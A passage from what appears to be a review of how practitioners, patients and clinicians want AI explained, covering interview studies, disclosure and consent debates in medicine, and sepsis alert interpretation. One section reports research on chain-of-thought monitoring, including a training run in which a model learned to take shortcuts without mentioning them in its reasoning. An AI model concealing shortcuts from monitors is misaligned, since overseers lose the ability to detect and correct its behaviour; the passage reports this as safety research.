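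Respondents with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy. People also did better with the simple models than with Shapley values. The setting was artificial, since most of the 11 data scientists hardly knew the dataset and the survey respondents could not explore it. An engineer who has worked with the same loan data for years may well spot a strange jump at 38. Even so, Bhatt and colleagues' finding that engineers receive the explanations does not show that they debug well with them.

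### Explanations between colleagues

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and found that much of the explaining happened between colleagues. They sort the people involved into builders, breakers and consumers. Builders design and test a model. Breakers, including doctors or business analysts who know the field, product managers and legal auditors, look for problems with it from a different perspective. Consumers use the output, and many work for the same company as the builders.

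Teams can start explaining a model before they build it. At a large bank, data scientists and compliance staff jointly wrote a paper explaining what each input meant and why using it would not break the law. A data engineer there said this made it easier to win the compliance team's trust later. Another interviewee had spent years building trust with auditors and lawyers, and in return his team got more freedom over which models it could use.

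This benefits the company, but such trust can spread too far. One designer interviewed worried that people trust AI because their colleagues seem to, and then build new systems on assumptions that nobody has checked.

People who used the models wanted explanations they could act on. A doctor told a data scientist in healthcare that he always looked at five things. A ranking of 200 inputs was no use to him, and even the top ten were little help if he could do nothing about them. At banks, sales representatives were often more curious than customers about why the model had refused a loan, because they wanted to turn refusals into approvals.

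One team gave the users of its scoring model a guarantee instead of an explanation. The users wanted to be sure that the model treated grades and law school admission test results sensibly. The engineers therefore built it so that a higher grade or test result could never lower anyone's score. Users could rely on this guarantee without understanding the rest of the calculation. An affected person could rely on it too, and it would be easier to check than a list of attributions, although it would not tell her why she failed.

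Hong and colleagues recruited people they knew and asked them to suggest others, which tends to produce a sample of like-minded professionals. Their categories are still useful, but they leave out a loan applicant, who does not build, test or use the model.

Some professionals would rather have someone to ask than a better explanation. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 people who had built or used AI systems, many of them for military command, intelligence analysis or similar work. The resulting "Stakeholder Playbook" lists what people in each role want explained and whom they need to reach. Lawyers, programme managers and system evaluators wanted access to engineers they trusted. Buyers wanted vendors who did not "dumb things down". One analyst made a habit of sitting next to the developer instead of dealing with the salesmen, because he could ask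 basic questions and look at examples.

Only three of the 18 participants said outright that they wanted to know how the AI worked, although the researchers had expected everyone to want better explanations. Several said that they didn't care or didn't need to know, but 11 said that they or others sometimes had to be able to examine the technical details. These answers are compatible if people want to investigate when something puzzles them but have little use for a standard explanation that is always on the screen. Many preferred to change the inputs and see what happened. They asked about the training data more often than about the algorithm, and they wanted examples of the system failing. One participant never fully understood a system but "worked with it enough to trust it".

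The interviewees were mid-career or senior, all had postgraduate degrees, and most were in a position to call a developer. A patient or a refused applicant rarely has the contacts or the chance to experiment. For them, the nearest equivalent would be a named person at the hospital or bank who can find out the answer.

### What has changed since 2020

Practitioners interviewed more recently have wider audiences in mind, but often have no standard way to explain things to them. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Seven named end users as an audience for their explanations, a broad label that could include a business team or a regulator. Of those seven, five had no standard practice for explaining anything to end users, one put results into plain language, and one built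 custom solutions. Practitioners often used Shapley values or a similar method, LIME, for technical colleagues. Ten of the 14 said that communicating with non-technical people was a problem.

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people at banks, AI suppliers, consultancies and similar firms between April and November 2025. They asked interviewees to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to defend the order. Most treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system had to meet before anything else counted. When asked whom explanations were for, a manager at an AI supplier answered, "for the regulator mostly". A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a financial firm would not get approval without explainability, but a supplier in a market with weaker supervision said that hardly anyone asked how the model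 worked.

Staff at the banks struggled with the same charts that had confused the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study. One developer had built a credit model that used unusual data, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. He showed Shapley charts to the business team, who did not understand them because they were used to formulas with one fixed weight per input, like the 20 points per year of residence in the credit example. He had to sort the inputs by hand into those that raised the score steadily, those that lowered it steadily and those that affected it in a more complicated way.

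Since 2020, some firms have begun using language models to turn Shapley values into ordinary sentences. An executive at another supplier warned that these fluent explanations may have little to do with the actual input, and he wanted staff to keep checking by hand. Speed also remains a problem. A bank developer said that searching for counterfactuals in a big model takes a lot of computation.

People affected by a decision do sometimes get a simple reason for it. The consultant who certifies systems gave the example of a customer who was refused because their balance was too low. The explanation becomes more technical closer to the developers and auditors. A customer can check a low balance and perhaps change it, which makes it a better reason than the 55% attributed to age in 2020. But it is a good explanation only if the balance actually determined the refusal.

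Comparing these interviews with those of Bhatt and colleagues is not a reliable way to measure progress. People in finance talk about regulators because regulators supervise finance, and the data scientists in the 2020 study already mentioned audits and complaints. Evite and colleagues recruited mainly in Europe, through an EU-funded research network and social media, and interviewed no customers. They point out that people may not mention abandoned projects or quiet breaches of the rules.

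A study at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck suggests that the confusion about purpose has also lasted. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) gave eight practitioners a real case, a safety feature that monitors the side of a truck for pedestrians and cyclists. The participants had to draw up requirements for explaining the feature, write them down precisely and check them, while thinking aloud. They did not agree on what an explanation was or whom it should serve. In brainstorming sessions they drifted back to performance and safety, which they knew how to measure.

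The vagueness at the start made the requirements hard to check later. A tester cannot test a requirement such as "the system shall explain its warnings". A tester could check whether a driver can say, straight after a warning, which side the cyclist is on, but to write that requirement the team must first decide that the explanation is for the driver. When the participants checked their requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help anybody. They also had trouble with the legal terms and had no lawyer in the room. These are early results from one company, whose staff the researchers reached through existing contacts. They are consistent with what Bhatt and colleagues heard six years earlier, which suggests that immature software is not the only cause of the problem.

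### Reading a model's written reasoning

Developers of language models can read a model's chain of thought, a source of transparency that the engineers of 2020 lacked. They may read there, in plain English, that the model is about to cheat on a test, whereas a Shapley chart gives them numbers to interpret. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that monitoring this text has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour. It also warns that monitoring may not remain useful if training methods, data or model size change, and proposes tests to track its usefulness.

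Google DeepMind's safety team explains that the text is readable because models learn from human writing and so tend to reason in human language. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, the team describes an automatic rater that measures how legible the reasoning is, and a framework for deciding when developers can train on it without making it less legible. The team is also preparing for a time when developers can no longer rely on the text.

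A mistake at Google showed how training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how the company penalised a model during training for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of completing a task without doing it properly. In one training run, the company accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

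A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and training rewards both. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have greatly overestimated its improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

In Google's case, the developer's own attempt to improve behaviour made the text less informative. This differs from the unfaithful answers that researchers find by planting hints in prompts, which leave something out although nobody trained the model to hide it. A company that deliberately made its model's reasoning look tidy for customers could also make it less informative, without intending to deceive anyone. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki on chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring: "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively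 diminishing".

A developer can compare the model's written reasoning with what the model did over thousands of tasks to find out how much the reasoning omits. A hospital or bank that buys the model might run a smaller comparison on its own cases. Patients and loan applicants would need the developer, hospital or bank to publish the results.

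## Focus groups and interviews with patients

Researchers who have asked patients what they want to know about AI have mostly used interviews and focus groups. Patients wanted to know whether a tool worked for people like them, who checked it and where their data went. They asked fairly little about how a model had reached a particular output. They disagreed about whether a doctor needs to mention AI at all.

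### What heart patients asked

The most detailed list of patients' questions comes from Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025), in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*. In October and November 2022 they held three online focus groups with 42 patients from across the United States. The discussions took place in writing. Over two days, participants logged in under anonymous names, answered questions and commented on each other's replies. The researchers described four AI tools for them to discuss:

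- a smartwatch that monitors the heart's electrical activity
- a stethoscope that classifies heart murmurs
- a system that follows a patient's condition after a heart attack
- a hospital system that estimates the risk of sepsis after surgery

The participants' questions fell into three clusters. The first was about the tool: its name, purpose and manufacturer, the data it was trained on, how well it had performed, and its limits and risks. In the second, about oversight, participants asked who had approved the tool, who monitored it, whether their own clinicians reviewed its results, and whether anyone would share or sell their data. In the third, about the effect on their care, they asked what part AI would play in decisions, what it added to the usual procedure, and what it would cost them.

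Some of this information mattered because it affected trust. Participants were more willing to trust a tool if it came from a reliable manufacturer, kept their data secure and had evidence that it was accurate. One participant wanted to know that "people like me have been represented in the tests". Many said they would trust a result once their own care team had reviewed it and agreed with it.

When patients talked about oversight, their trust depended less on facts about the software than on the people and institutions responsible for it. Relying on others saves patients a lot of effort but can mislead them. One participant would have felt comfortable knowing that the FDA had approved a tool, but might not have realised that the FDA can clear a tool based on its similarity to an older device, as it did with the Johns Hopkins sepsis system.

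The researchers also asked multiple-choice questions. Of the 42 participants, 33 thought AI tools needed labels, and 28 said it was important or very important for their care team to tell them about every use of AI. Thirty-one wanted their clinician to explain how they had made a decision based on an AI result, which a feature attribution can't do because it doesn't include the clinician's reasoning.

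In the written discussion, some participants said they did not need to hear about AI that scheduled appointments, but did want to know about AI that monitored them or helped with a diagnosis. One gave a practical reason for wanting to know: "if something goes wrong, I will know who to contact".

Labels drew both support and doubts. One participant pointed out that many people do not understand everything on a nutrition label, and another thought a label might oversimplify the technology. Participants also suggested consent forms, videos and a note in the after-visit summary. They often wanted to hear about AI from their own doctor.

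Stroud and colleagues recruited from a registry of people who had volunteered for health research, and 34 of the 42 participants had at least a bachelor's degree. We therefore cannot use their answers to estimate what share of all patients want labels. The participants were also imagining most of these situations, and someone who has just received a smartwatch warning might ask different questions. The groups met in the weeks before ChatGPT came out, and none of the four tools wrote text or talked to patients.

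### Scribes, scans and chatbots

*Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Foresman, Biro and colleagues, 2025) included tools of this newer kind. In a single two-hour session, 17 patients and family members discussed five scenarios in groups of two to four and rated their comfort with each from 1 (least) to 5 (most). One participant's parents were already putting their doctor's notes into ChatGPT to understand them.

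| Scenario | Average comfort | What participants wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| A scribe app listens to a check-up and writes the doctor's notes | 4.24 | Who can get at the data? Can I review the notes before they go into my record? |
| Software finds a slipped disc on a scan after the radiologist saw nothing, and the radiologist confirms it | 4.00 | How accurate is it? Does it work for all kinds of people? Did the AI find this? |
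| Software suggests that the doctor offer an HIV test | 3.94 | Does it follow current standards of care? What information is it using? |
| A chatbot in the patient's online account comments on records and test results | 3.68 | Is this a summary or an interpretation? Does it allow for my diet and habits? |
| A computer-generated human tells a patient by video that they have diabetes, with no doctor present | 1.68 | Is it mining my data? |

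Participants wanted to hear about the AI in advance. One person wanted time to learn about the scribe process and think it over before deciding. In messages, participants wanted a clear distinction between text from the AI and text from a clinician.

More information would probably not have made the virtual human more acceptable to participants. They knew what it was, and some liked the idea of asking it follow-up questions after an appointment, but they objected to hearing a serious diagnosis without a doctor there. One said of a brain tumour, "I don't want AI telling me that". The differences between the other four scenarios are too small to rank them reliably with 17 people. Foresman and colleagues recruited participants partly through a patient advisory council and a university network, and 14 of the 17 had a degree.

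### What an explanation would answer

For the slipped disc, the software could explain its output by adding a heatmap to the scan, and the radiologist could point to the highlighted area while talking to the patient. The table shows how far this kind of explanation of a single output, or a feature attribution, could answer the questions from both studies.

| Patient's question | Would an explanation of the output answer it? | What else would help |
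|---|---|---|
| How did it reach this result? | Partly, if the explanation is faithful and someone puts it into plain words | A conversation with the doctor |
| What information about me did it use? | Partly, because it may list the inputs but not show whether they were correct | Access to the record |
| Did the AI find this, or did my doctor? | No | A line in the report |
| Does my doctor agree, and why? | No | The doctor's own reasons |
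| How often is it wrong for people like me? | No | Test results for different groups of patients |
| Who makes it, and who checks it? | No | A label or model card |
| Who else gets my data? | No | A privacy notice |
| What will it cost me? | No | A price from the hospital |
| Will you use AI at my appointment? | No, because the output comes later | Notice beforehand |

A hospital could answer several of these questions once for each tool, since the manufacturer and the test results are the same for every patient. Others, such as whether the doctor agreed with the software, depend on the case. Those need only a sentence in the patient's record or a short conversation, not a new explanation method.

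Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, argue that reliability is a better standard for medical AI than explainability. Most doctors could not explain exactly how a CT scanner works, but they use its images because the machine is reliable. The comparison is sound if the AI has been tested as thoroughly as the scanner.

However, the patients Stein and colleagues interviewed were less willing to give up on explanations. The 20 interviewees were members of patient and family advisory councils at nine sites of a New Jersey hospital network. Being able to explain a model and check the reasoning behind its use was central to what they said about trusting AI systems.

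Participants in *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers* (2026) also differed on whether they wanted an explanation. One carer said a GP would win their trust by explaining what the computer showed and how it was helping with the decision. Others thought they would not understand an explanation and were content to rely on the National Health Service (NHS) to test its software.

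### The case for saying nothing

Most patients in these focus groups and interviews had never encountered the AI they were discussing. *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues, 2025), however, covers two English hospitals that had tried out AI software for reading stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart while it is working hard. Between May and December 2023, the researchers interviewed nine patients, 16 clinicians and five of the software's developers. Eight of the patients had taken part in a trial of the software.

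Patients with relevant experience still disagreed about what they needed to know. Some wanted to know why the hospital was using AI and whether anyone had certified it as safe. Another cared about getting the result and was "not really worried about how that outcome was achieved". Some participants thought that nobody would need to mention AI once it became a normal part of healthcare. One developer pointed out that doctors do not tell patients when they look something up in a book or on the internet.

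*Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* (Rainey, McFadden and Gill, 2026) reports interviews with seven members of the public and six clinicians in Northern Ireland, where lung cancer services had not yet adopted AI. One member of the public said that using AI was like "consulting with a colleague", as long as a qualified person made the final decision. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026), a Belgian patient compared asking about AI to asking a plumber which tools he was using, which the patient said he would not do.

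Some people also worry that telling patients about AI could do harm. A participant in *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy* (2026) thought that a notice about AI would only raise more questions, such as whether the procedure needed a second tube and would hurt more. A radiographer in Northern Ireland was concerned that an irrational fear of computers might lead some patients to turn down a tool that would have helped them.

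The Belgian study also included 11 physicians, some of whom worried that patients who saw every spot the software marked might become anxious and have unnecessary tests. Software designed to miss as few cancers as possible also marks many harmless spots. This is a strong argument against giving patients the raw output without comment, but a much weaker one against telling them that the hospital uses the software.

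Clinicians also have little time. Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, held three focus groups in May and June 2025 with 19 people at the Texas Medical Center, a group of more than 60 institutions in Houston. One clinician expected to spend most of an appointment explaining AI if patients had to be told about it. A bioinformatician, a specialist in biological data, asked whether surgeons would also need permission for each type of suture. The bioinformatician added that if a doctor on call at night had to report every search, the bigger danger might be that the doctor would not look something up.

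These fears are predictions that interviews cannot test. A trial in which researchers tell only some patients that AI drafted a message is a better way to measure the effects of disclosure.

### The case for telling patients

Another of the Belgian patients wanted to know about AI because it would show that the doctor's opinion "has also been influenced by artificial intelligence". This answers the comparison with a plumber's tools quite well, because diagnostic software, unlike a wrench, produces an assessment that the doctor may adopt.

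Stein and colleagues respond similarly to the comparison with a colleague. A doctor decides when to consult a colleague, but AI often appears on the screen unasked and prompts the doctor to act. AI may also be harder to explain, and the evidence that it benefits patients is inconsistent. Their last argument is that patients say they want to know. In their survey, the council members rated their agreement that all patients should be informed at an average of 4.48 out of 5.

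Disclosure also has practical uses. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2026) points out that patients who know AI contributed to a scan can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that might otherwise go unnoticed.

The English heart study provides another reason, although its participants did not present it as one. The software rejected some images that clinicians could read well. Getting images it would accept took longer, especially at first, so some patients spent more time on dobutamine, a drug that makes the heart work harder. Patients described it as uncomfortable, and some found it frightening. One clinician thought the effect of the extra time was not significant but "certainly not absent". Unlike looking something up in a book, using AI that lengthens the examination changes what happens to the patient, so it is hard to see it as purely the doctor's business.

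The software also rated some scans normal or low-risk when the clinicians had found heart disease. In at least two of these cases, the doctors referred the patient for further tests or treatment. One clinician said the software had never correctly found disease that they had missed. These clinicians' recollections do not measure the software's accuracy, but they show why patients wanted a doctor to check its results.

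A member of the public in Northern Ireland suggested a compromise in which patients would have a choice while a hospital is still testing a tool, but not once the tool is "tried and tested". Someone would have to decide when a tool has reached that point. Epic's sepsis model was already in wide use when an outside validation found that it was much worse at telling patients with sepsis from those without than the company had reported. A hospital that wants to stop asking patients should at least have good results for the tool from its own wards.

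The two sides of this dispute are not strictly patients and clinicians. Ulizio and colleagues report that patient advocates and ethicists tended to favour disclosure while clinicians raised practical objections, but only two of their 19 participants were patient advocates. In *From resistance to reliance* (2026), ten of 18 radiologists said patients should be informed and able to consent, while five saw no need for disclosure if a radiologist reviewed the result.

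The setting may matter more than the profession. In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance* (2025), a study of AI that helps diagnose prostate cancer from tissue samples, every patient who responded wanted the pathology report to state that AI had been used. Adding a line to a report takes no appointment time, so it avoids the clinicians' main practical objection.

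### Asking for permission

A patient who wants to know about AI may not want to decide whether the hospital uses it. The council members strongly agreed that patients should be informed, but they were close to neutral about an opt-out (3.33 out of 5). They are not typical patients, since 17 of the 21 who completed the survey had a degree and 20 were white.

The heart patients in Stroud and colleagues' focus groups were divided on consent. Some assumed that doctors would use AI without asking, as they do with any other computer system. Others wanted to give permission once, only for particular uses, or every time. Patients were more concerned about consent when their data might go to outside companies than when their own care team used it.

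Letting patients refuse AI also creates problems. A physician in Houston could not think of a way to turn some of the models off, and wondered whether a patient who objected to them could still receive care. A nurse in Northern Ireland thought patients should know about AI, but asked what would happen if they refused it when it was built into the process. One colonoscopy patient wanted the invitation letter to mention the AI because, once a patient is in the room, "there's no turning back". Many others in that study saw no reason to offer a choice.

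Some of the Houston participants therefore suggested telling patients about AI without letting them opt out. The groups also suggested a sliding scale, with more disclosure the more directly AI affects a decision or communicates with the patient. A doctor would not have to mention a risk calculator, but would have to mention AI that wrote a message or visit notes. These examples fit the scale poorly, because a risk score might help decide whether someone has an operation, which matters more to most people than whether AI drafted a message.

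Stein and colleagues propose three levels based mainly on risk:

- **Disclosure** for low-risk tools. The hospital states on its website or in its leaflets that it uses them, and the patient does not have to do anything.
- **Assent** for tools of intermediate risk. Staff tell the patient and go ahead only if the patient agrees. An AI scribe belongs here because it records private conversations and can put mistakes into the record. If the patient says no, the doctor writes the notes.
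- **Informed consent** for high-risk tools. The clinician discusses the risks, benefits and alternatives. This also applies to an intermediate-risk tool if refusing it would put the patient at greater risk. Their example is a chatbot that has been shown to make therapy for depression more effective.

This scheme handles refusal better than the sliding scale because it accounts for what happens to a patient who says no. But each hospital rates its own tools, and a hospital that wants to avoid long conversations has a reason to rate them as low-risk. The scheme also depends heavily on its designers' judgement. They used Google's Gemini to sort the interview answers into themes, and in a check on three transcripts, its agreement with human coders was only 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human coders' agreement with each other was little better, at 0.38.

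The law has begun to settle part of the dispute. Texas now requires clinicians to disclose AI used for diagnosis, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) reports that Italy requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care. In England, hospitals preparing to use AI on chest scans had no formal duty to tell patients, and *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025) reports what they planned to do. Four hospital networks intended to use posters, leaflets and local or social media, and one was considering contacting patients directly. Another would tell patients only if they asked, and two had no plans to tell them. Staff recognised that patients might find out anyway by reading their records.

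## Interviews and workshops with clinicians

Many patients say they will trust an AI result once their own doctor has checked it, and the doctor needs information to do that. In interviews, clinicians mostly want to know how often a tool is right, whether it suits the patient in front of them, and what to do next. They ask for little about how the software works internally.

### Alarms in intensive care

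Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed 10 clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked the clinicians to imagine using a machine learning tool. In the intensive care scenario, the tool raises an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest that the clinician had not suspected. In the emergency scenario, it gives a high-risk score to a patient who looks well.

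The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which measurements had set off the alarm so they could compare these with their own reasoning. Intensive care clinicians also wanted to see what had changed in the patient's condition.

The clinicians did not expect a perfect model, and they could accept poor accuracy if they knew the reason for it, such as a missing part of the patient's history. Good test results might persuade them to try a tool, but they would keep using it only if it was right about their own patients. One senior clinician assumed that if something was on a computer, "somebody had already figured it out".

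Some explanation methods that researchers had worked hard on did not appeal to the clinicians. Similar past cases might help with a difficult diagnosis, but clinicians in a hurry had no time to read them. Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals would be equally unhelpful in intensive care. A list of important inputs can also waste time, for example by highlighting a patient's age when the next step is the same at every age.

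Many of the clinicians worried about alarm fatigue, and some suggested that the tool report a result only when it was very certain. That would reduce false alarms but miss more patients, and the clinicians were not asked how many missed patients they would accept. Most of the 10 clinicians already knew about machine learning research or took part in it, so their colleagues might have asked for something more basic.

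### What pathologists wanted to know first

A team at Google studied an earlier stage, when doctors first start using an AI assistant. For *Hello AI* (2019), they interviewed 21 pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, before, during and after showing them a model's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know much more than the reasons for a particular prediction. They compared the assistant to a colleague they might ask for a second opinion, and wanted to know its standards and how far its judgement tends to match their own, as they would with a colleague.

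In a follow-up, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, sorted these requests into four kinds of information:

- how well the assistant performs, both overall and on cases that people find hard
- what information it uses, and whether that includes the patient's history
- its medical "point of view", meaning who labelled the training cases and whether it tends to grade cancers severely or leniently
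- what its designers optimised it for, such as catching every tumour or avoiding false alarms

The team then wrote materials to train pathologists to use the assistant and found that ordinary accuracy figures did not help much. Pathologists did not know their own error rates on each type of case, so they had nothing to compare the figures with. If the assistant is correct on 85% of cases of a certain type, a pathologist who is correct on 70% of them should probably defer to it, but one who is correct on 95% should not.

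The engineers had found that the model was especially good at telling the mildest cancers, grade group 1, from those in grade group 2. The team therefore advised pathologists who were hesitating between the two groups to think carefully about the assistant's answer if it was group 1, to avoid grading the cancer too high.

Pathologists asked some questions that the team could not answer at first, such as how the model handled crushed tissue, which nobody had labelled in the samples. The team later added labels of this kind, which helped improve both the model and the training materials. Pathologists also considered a missed tumour worse than a false alarm, because they could catch a false alarm themselves, so the engineers adjusted the model accordingly.

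Twenty pathologists used the assistant in a study, and 17 gave feedback afterwards. Nine of the 17 mentioned the advice about grade groups. With the assistant, these nine averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without it, the two groups did about equally well (71% and 69%). Cai and colleagues made this comparison only after the study was over, and people who remember advice may pay more attention to the assistant, so the result does not prove that the advice worked. It does suggest that brief advice about when to listen to the assistant can be more useful than detailed statistics.

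### One sepsis warning

The Toronto clinicians were thinking about a single patient, while the pathologists were thinking about a tool they might use for years. A sepsis alert raises both kinds of question. Suppose a physician receives an alert that a man who had surgery two days ago is at high risk of sepsis. His heart rate has risen from 85 to 115 since the morning, and she has to decide quickly whether to examine him, order tests or start treatment.

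| When | Question | An answer that would help |
|---|---|---|
| At the bedside | How certain is it? | About one in five patients with this alert have sepsis |
| At the bedside | Does it hold for this patient? | The model has no record of his surgery, and pain or bleeding can also raise the heart rate |
| At the bedside | What should I check? | His last blood test is 14 hours old, so repeat it |
| Before adoption | Where did anyone test it? | On past patients at two other hospitals |
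| Before adoption | On whom? | Adults arriving in the emergency department, few of them recovering from surgery |
| Before adoption | When does it fail? | It misses more cases among people taking drugs that slow the heart |

A feature attribution would help with the second and third questions. If most of the score comes from the man's heart rate, the physician can look for other causes of a fast heartbeat. She might also discover that the reading came from a loose sensor.

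The attribution would not tell her how likely the alert is to be correct, because that depends partly on how common sepsis is in her ward. Suppose the tool flags 80% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In a ward where 30 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, it flags 24 of those 30 and 97 of the other 970, so about one alert in five is correct. If 100 of every 1,000 have sepsis, it flags 80 of them and 90 of the others, so nearly half the alerts are correct. Two patients in different wards could therefore have identical measurements, scores and attributions but quite different chances of having sepsis.

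This calculation assumes the tool is equally good in both wards, which a hospital has to check for itself. Epic's model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis.

Clinicians cannot safely use the score on the screen in place of local figures. A physician at Duke who read an alert score of 60% as a 60% chance of sepsis would have overestimated the risk at least threefold. She has no time to look up the real figure during an emergency, so someone at the hospital has to calculate it in advance and present it in a form she can use at a glance.

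### Clinicians and regulators in the same workshops

The UK's regulator of medical software, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), brought together 18 clinicians, regulators and data scientists for four workshops. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes these workshops, whose members came from the MHRA, the NHS, universities and companies, among others.

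The data scientists built three models to predict heart attacks, using records for 10,000 imaginary patients. Each record had 22 items, such as age, smoking and existing illnesses. The first model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs like the credit score formula. The second was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the third was a neural network. The group looked at how well each model performed and at several kinds of explanation.

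The clinicians wanted to know how well a tool performed overall and whether a regulator had approved it. They cared more about the data and clinical assumptions behind the tool than about its internal logic, and they preferred to hear about the data and assumptions in a short briefing before using it. The pathologists had asked for much the same thing.

The regulators also asked about performance, specifically whether a model was fair, in what situations it did badly and which groups of patients were worse off as a result. They wanted the documentation to name those groups.

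They also valued global explanations, which showed that the three models relied on different inputs. Age was the most influential in the random forest, while a history of angina was the most influential in the other two. Living in north-east England was among the top five inputs in the logistic regression. The regulators concluded that developers should compare several models and ask clinicians whether the most influential inputs make medical sense.

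If a simple model performs about as well as a complex one, the regulators would choose the simple one. The neural network was the hardest of the three models to understand and performed worst overall, so they would have lost nothing by rejecting it.

The regulators were much less interested in explanations of single predictions, though they worried about how clinicians would use them, and two of the cases show why. In both, the neural network was 97% confident that the patient was at high risk, but it was right about only one. For the patient it got wrong, the explanation listed an age over 75, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a past stroke. These are all good medical reasons to expect a heart attack, so a doctor who checked the explanation against her own knowledge would have found nothing wrong with it.

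The data scientists considered the bar charts used for the explanations simple, but the clinicians found them hard to read and thought that working out how the factors combined would take too long on a busy ward. A chart of counterfactuals listed changes that would lower a patient's risk, but one of them was impossible because it required the patient to be younger.

The researchers also ran a pilot with eight other clinicians and 10 of the artificial patients. The clinicians disagreed with the neural network about six patients, and in five of those cases they adopted the model's answer after seeing it with an explanation. Their accuracy improved overall, but for one high-risk patient they switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. The regulators saw this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

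Alattal and colleagues draw mostly cautious lessons. Developers should investigate cases where a model is confident and wrong, and counterfactuals should include only changes that a patient could make. Hospitals should train staff to recognise when to ignore a tool, and everyone in the workshops, including the clinicians, agreed on this.

Six of the 18 members wrote the paper, which does not report how many people held each view. The contrast between the two professions is plausible, given what each has to decide, but it comes from a single group that the regulator chose.

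### Radiologists and the cost of time

*From resistance to reliance* interviewed 18 radiologists at two university hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich. They already had experience with AI in clinical work or research, and their answers were even more practical.

| What mattered for trusting or using AI | Radiologists who mentioned it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Saving time | 18 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 17 |
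| The institution behind the tool | 16 |
| Evidence of performance, such as trials and published studies | 11 |
| Which patients the training data came from | 9 |
| Transparency | 9 |

One radiologist would probably not use even a very accurate tool if it took eight minutes to get the results into a report. Three others were willing to lose some time if patients benefited.

The nine who brought up transparency wanted to know who had made the software and how, how it reached its conclusions, and what might cause it to malfunction. But most participants did not need the full technical details and doubted they would understand them. Many compared AI to a CT or MRI scanner. "You should know the basics," one of them said. A radiologist who knows the basic physics of a scanner can tell when something has gone wrong with an image.

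These figures count what people mentioned in interviews that typically lasted half an hour, so the other nine may still have cared about transparency. The emphasis on speed also conflicts with the need for humans to stay in control of the diagnosis, which fifteen of the radiologists stressed. Seven worried about becoming too dependent on AI. The researchers point out that a heavy workload makes AI attractive and also leaves less time to check its results.

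### Four groups around one COVID-19 tool

Even doctors who use the same tool may want different things from it. For *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?*, Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo (2021) spent six months following a Nordic start-up that was building software for the pandemic. The software, which they call LungX, examined chest X-rays, marked abnormalities and calculated a score from 0 to 12 for how much of the lungs was affected. Hospitals could use the results to plan intensive care.

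The study describes the needs of four groups:

- **Developers** had to see whether the model was marking the right part of an X-ray, and whether the training images included faint cases as well as obvious ones.
- **Medical experts** labelled the training images and checked the output against their own judgement. Their checks, together with the hospital's, led the company to drop two of the six abnormalities that the software was meant to detect.
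- **Decision makers**, such as radiologists and intensive care doctors, had to know how to read the score and how far to let it influence them.
- **The wider audience**, meaning patients, needed somebody who could explain a decision and deal with objections.

The decision makers' needs varied with their jobs. The company expected that a radiologist would spot common problems unaided and mainly want a quick score, while a junior doctor in an emergency department might want help finding them. Intensive care doctors wanted a number for tracking a patient's progress, and radiologists at one hospital had been calculating it by hand. After talking to clinicians, the company replaced its heatmaps with simple boxes around the suspicious areas.

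Some needs were hard to meet with any display. A doctor who labelled images for the company said that when a colleague suspected pneumonia, he could ask why and then decide whether to trust the colleague, "but I can't really ask the network".

All these accounts come from nine interviews with seven of the company's employees. No hospital was using LungX yet, so Gerlings and colleagues did not interview any radiologists, intensive care doctors or patients, and they report only what the company expected these groups to need. They suggest that people who work closely with a model need more accurate explanations, while patients need simpler ones. However, a simpler explanation of the model would not have answered most of the American heart patients' questions.

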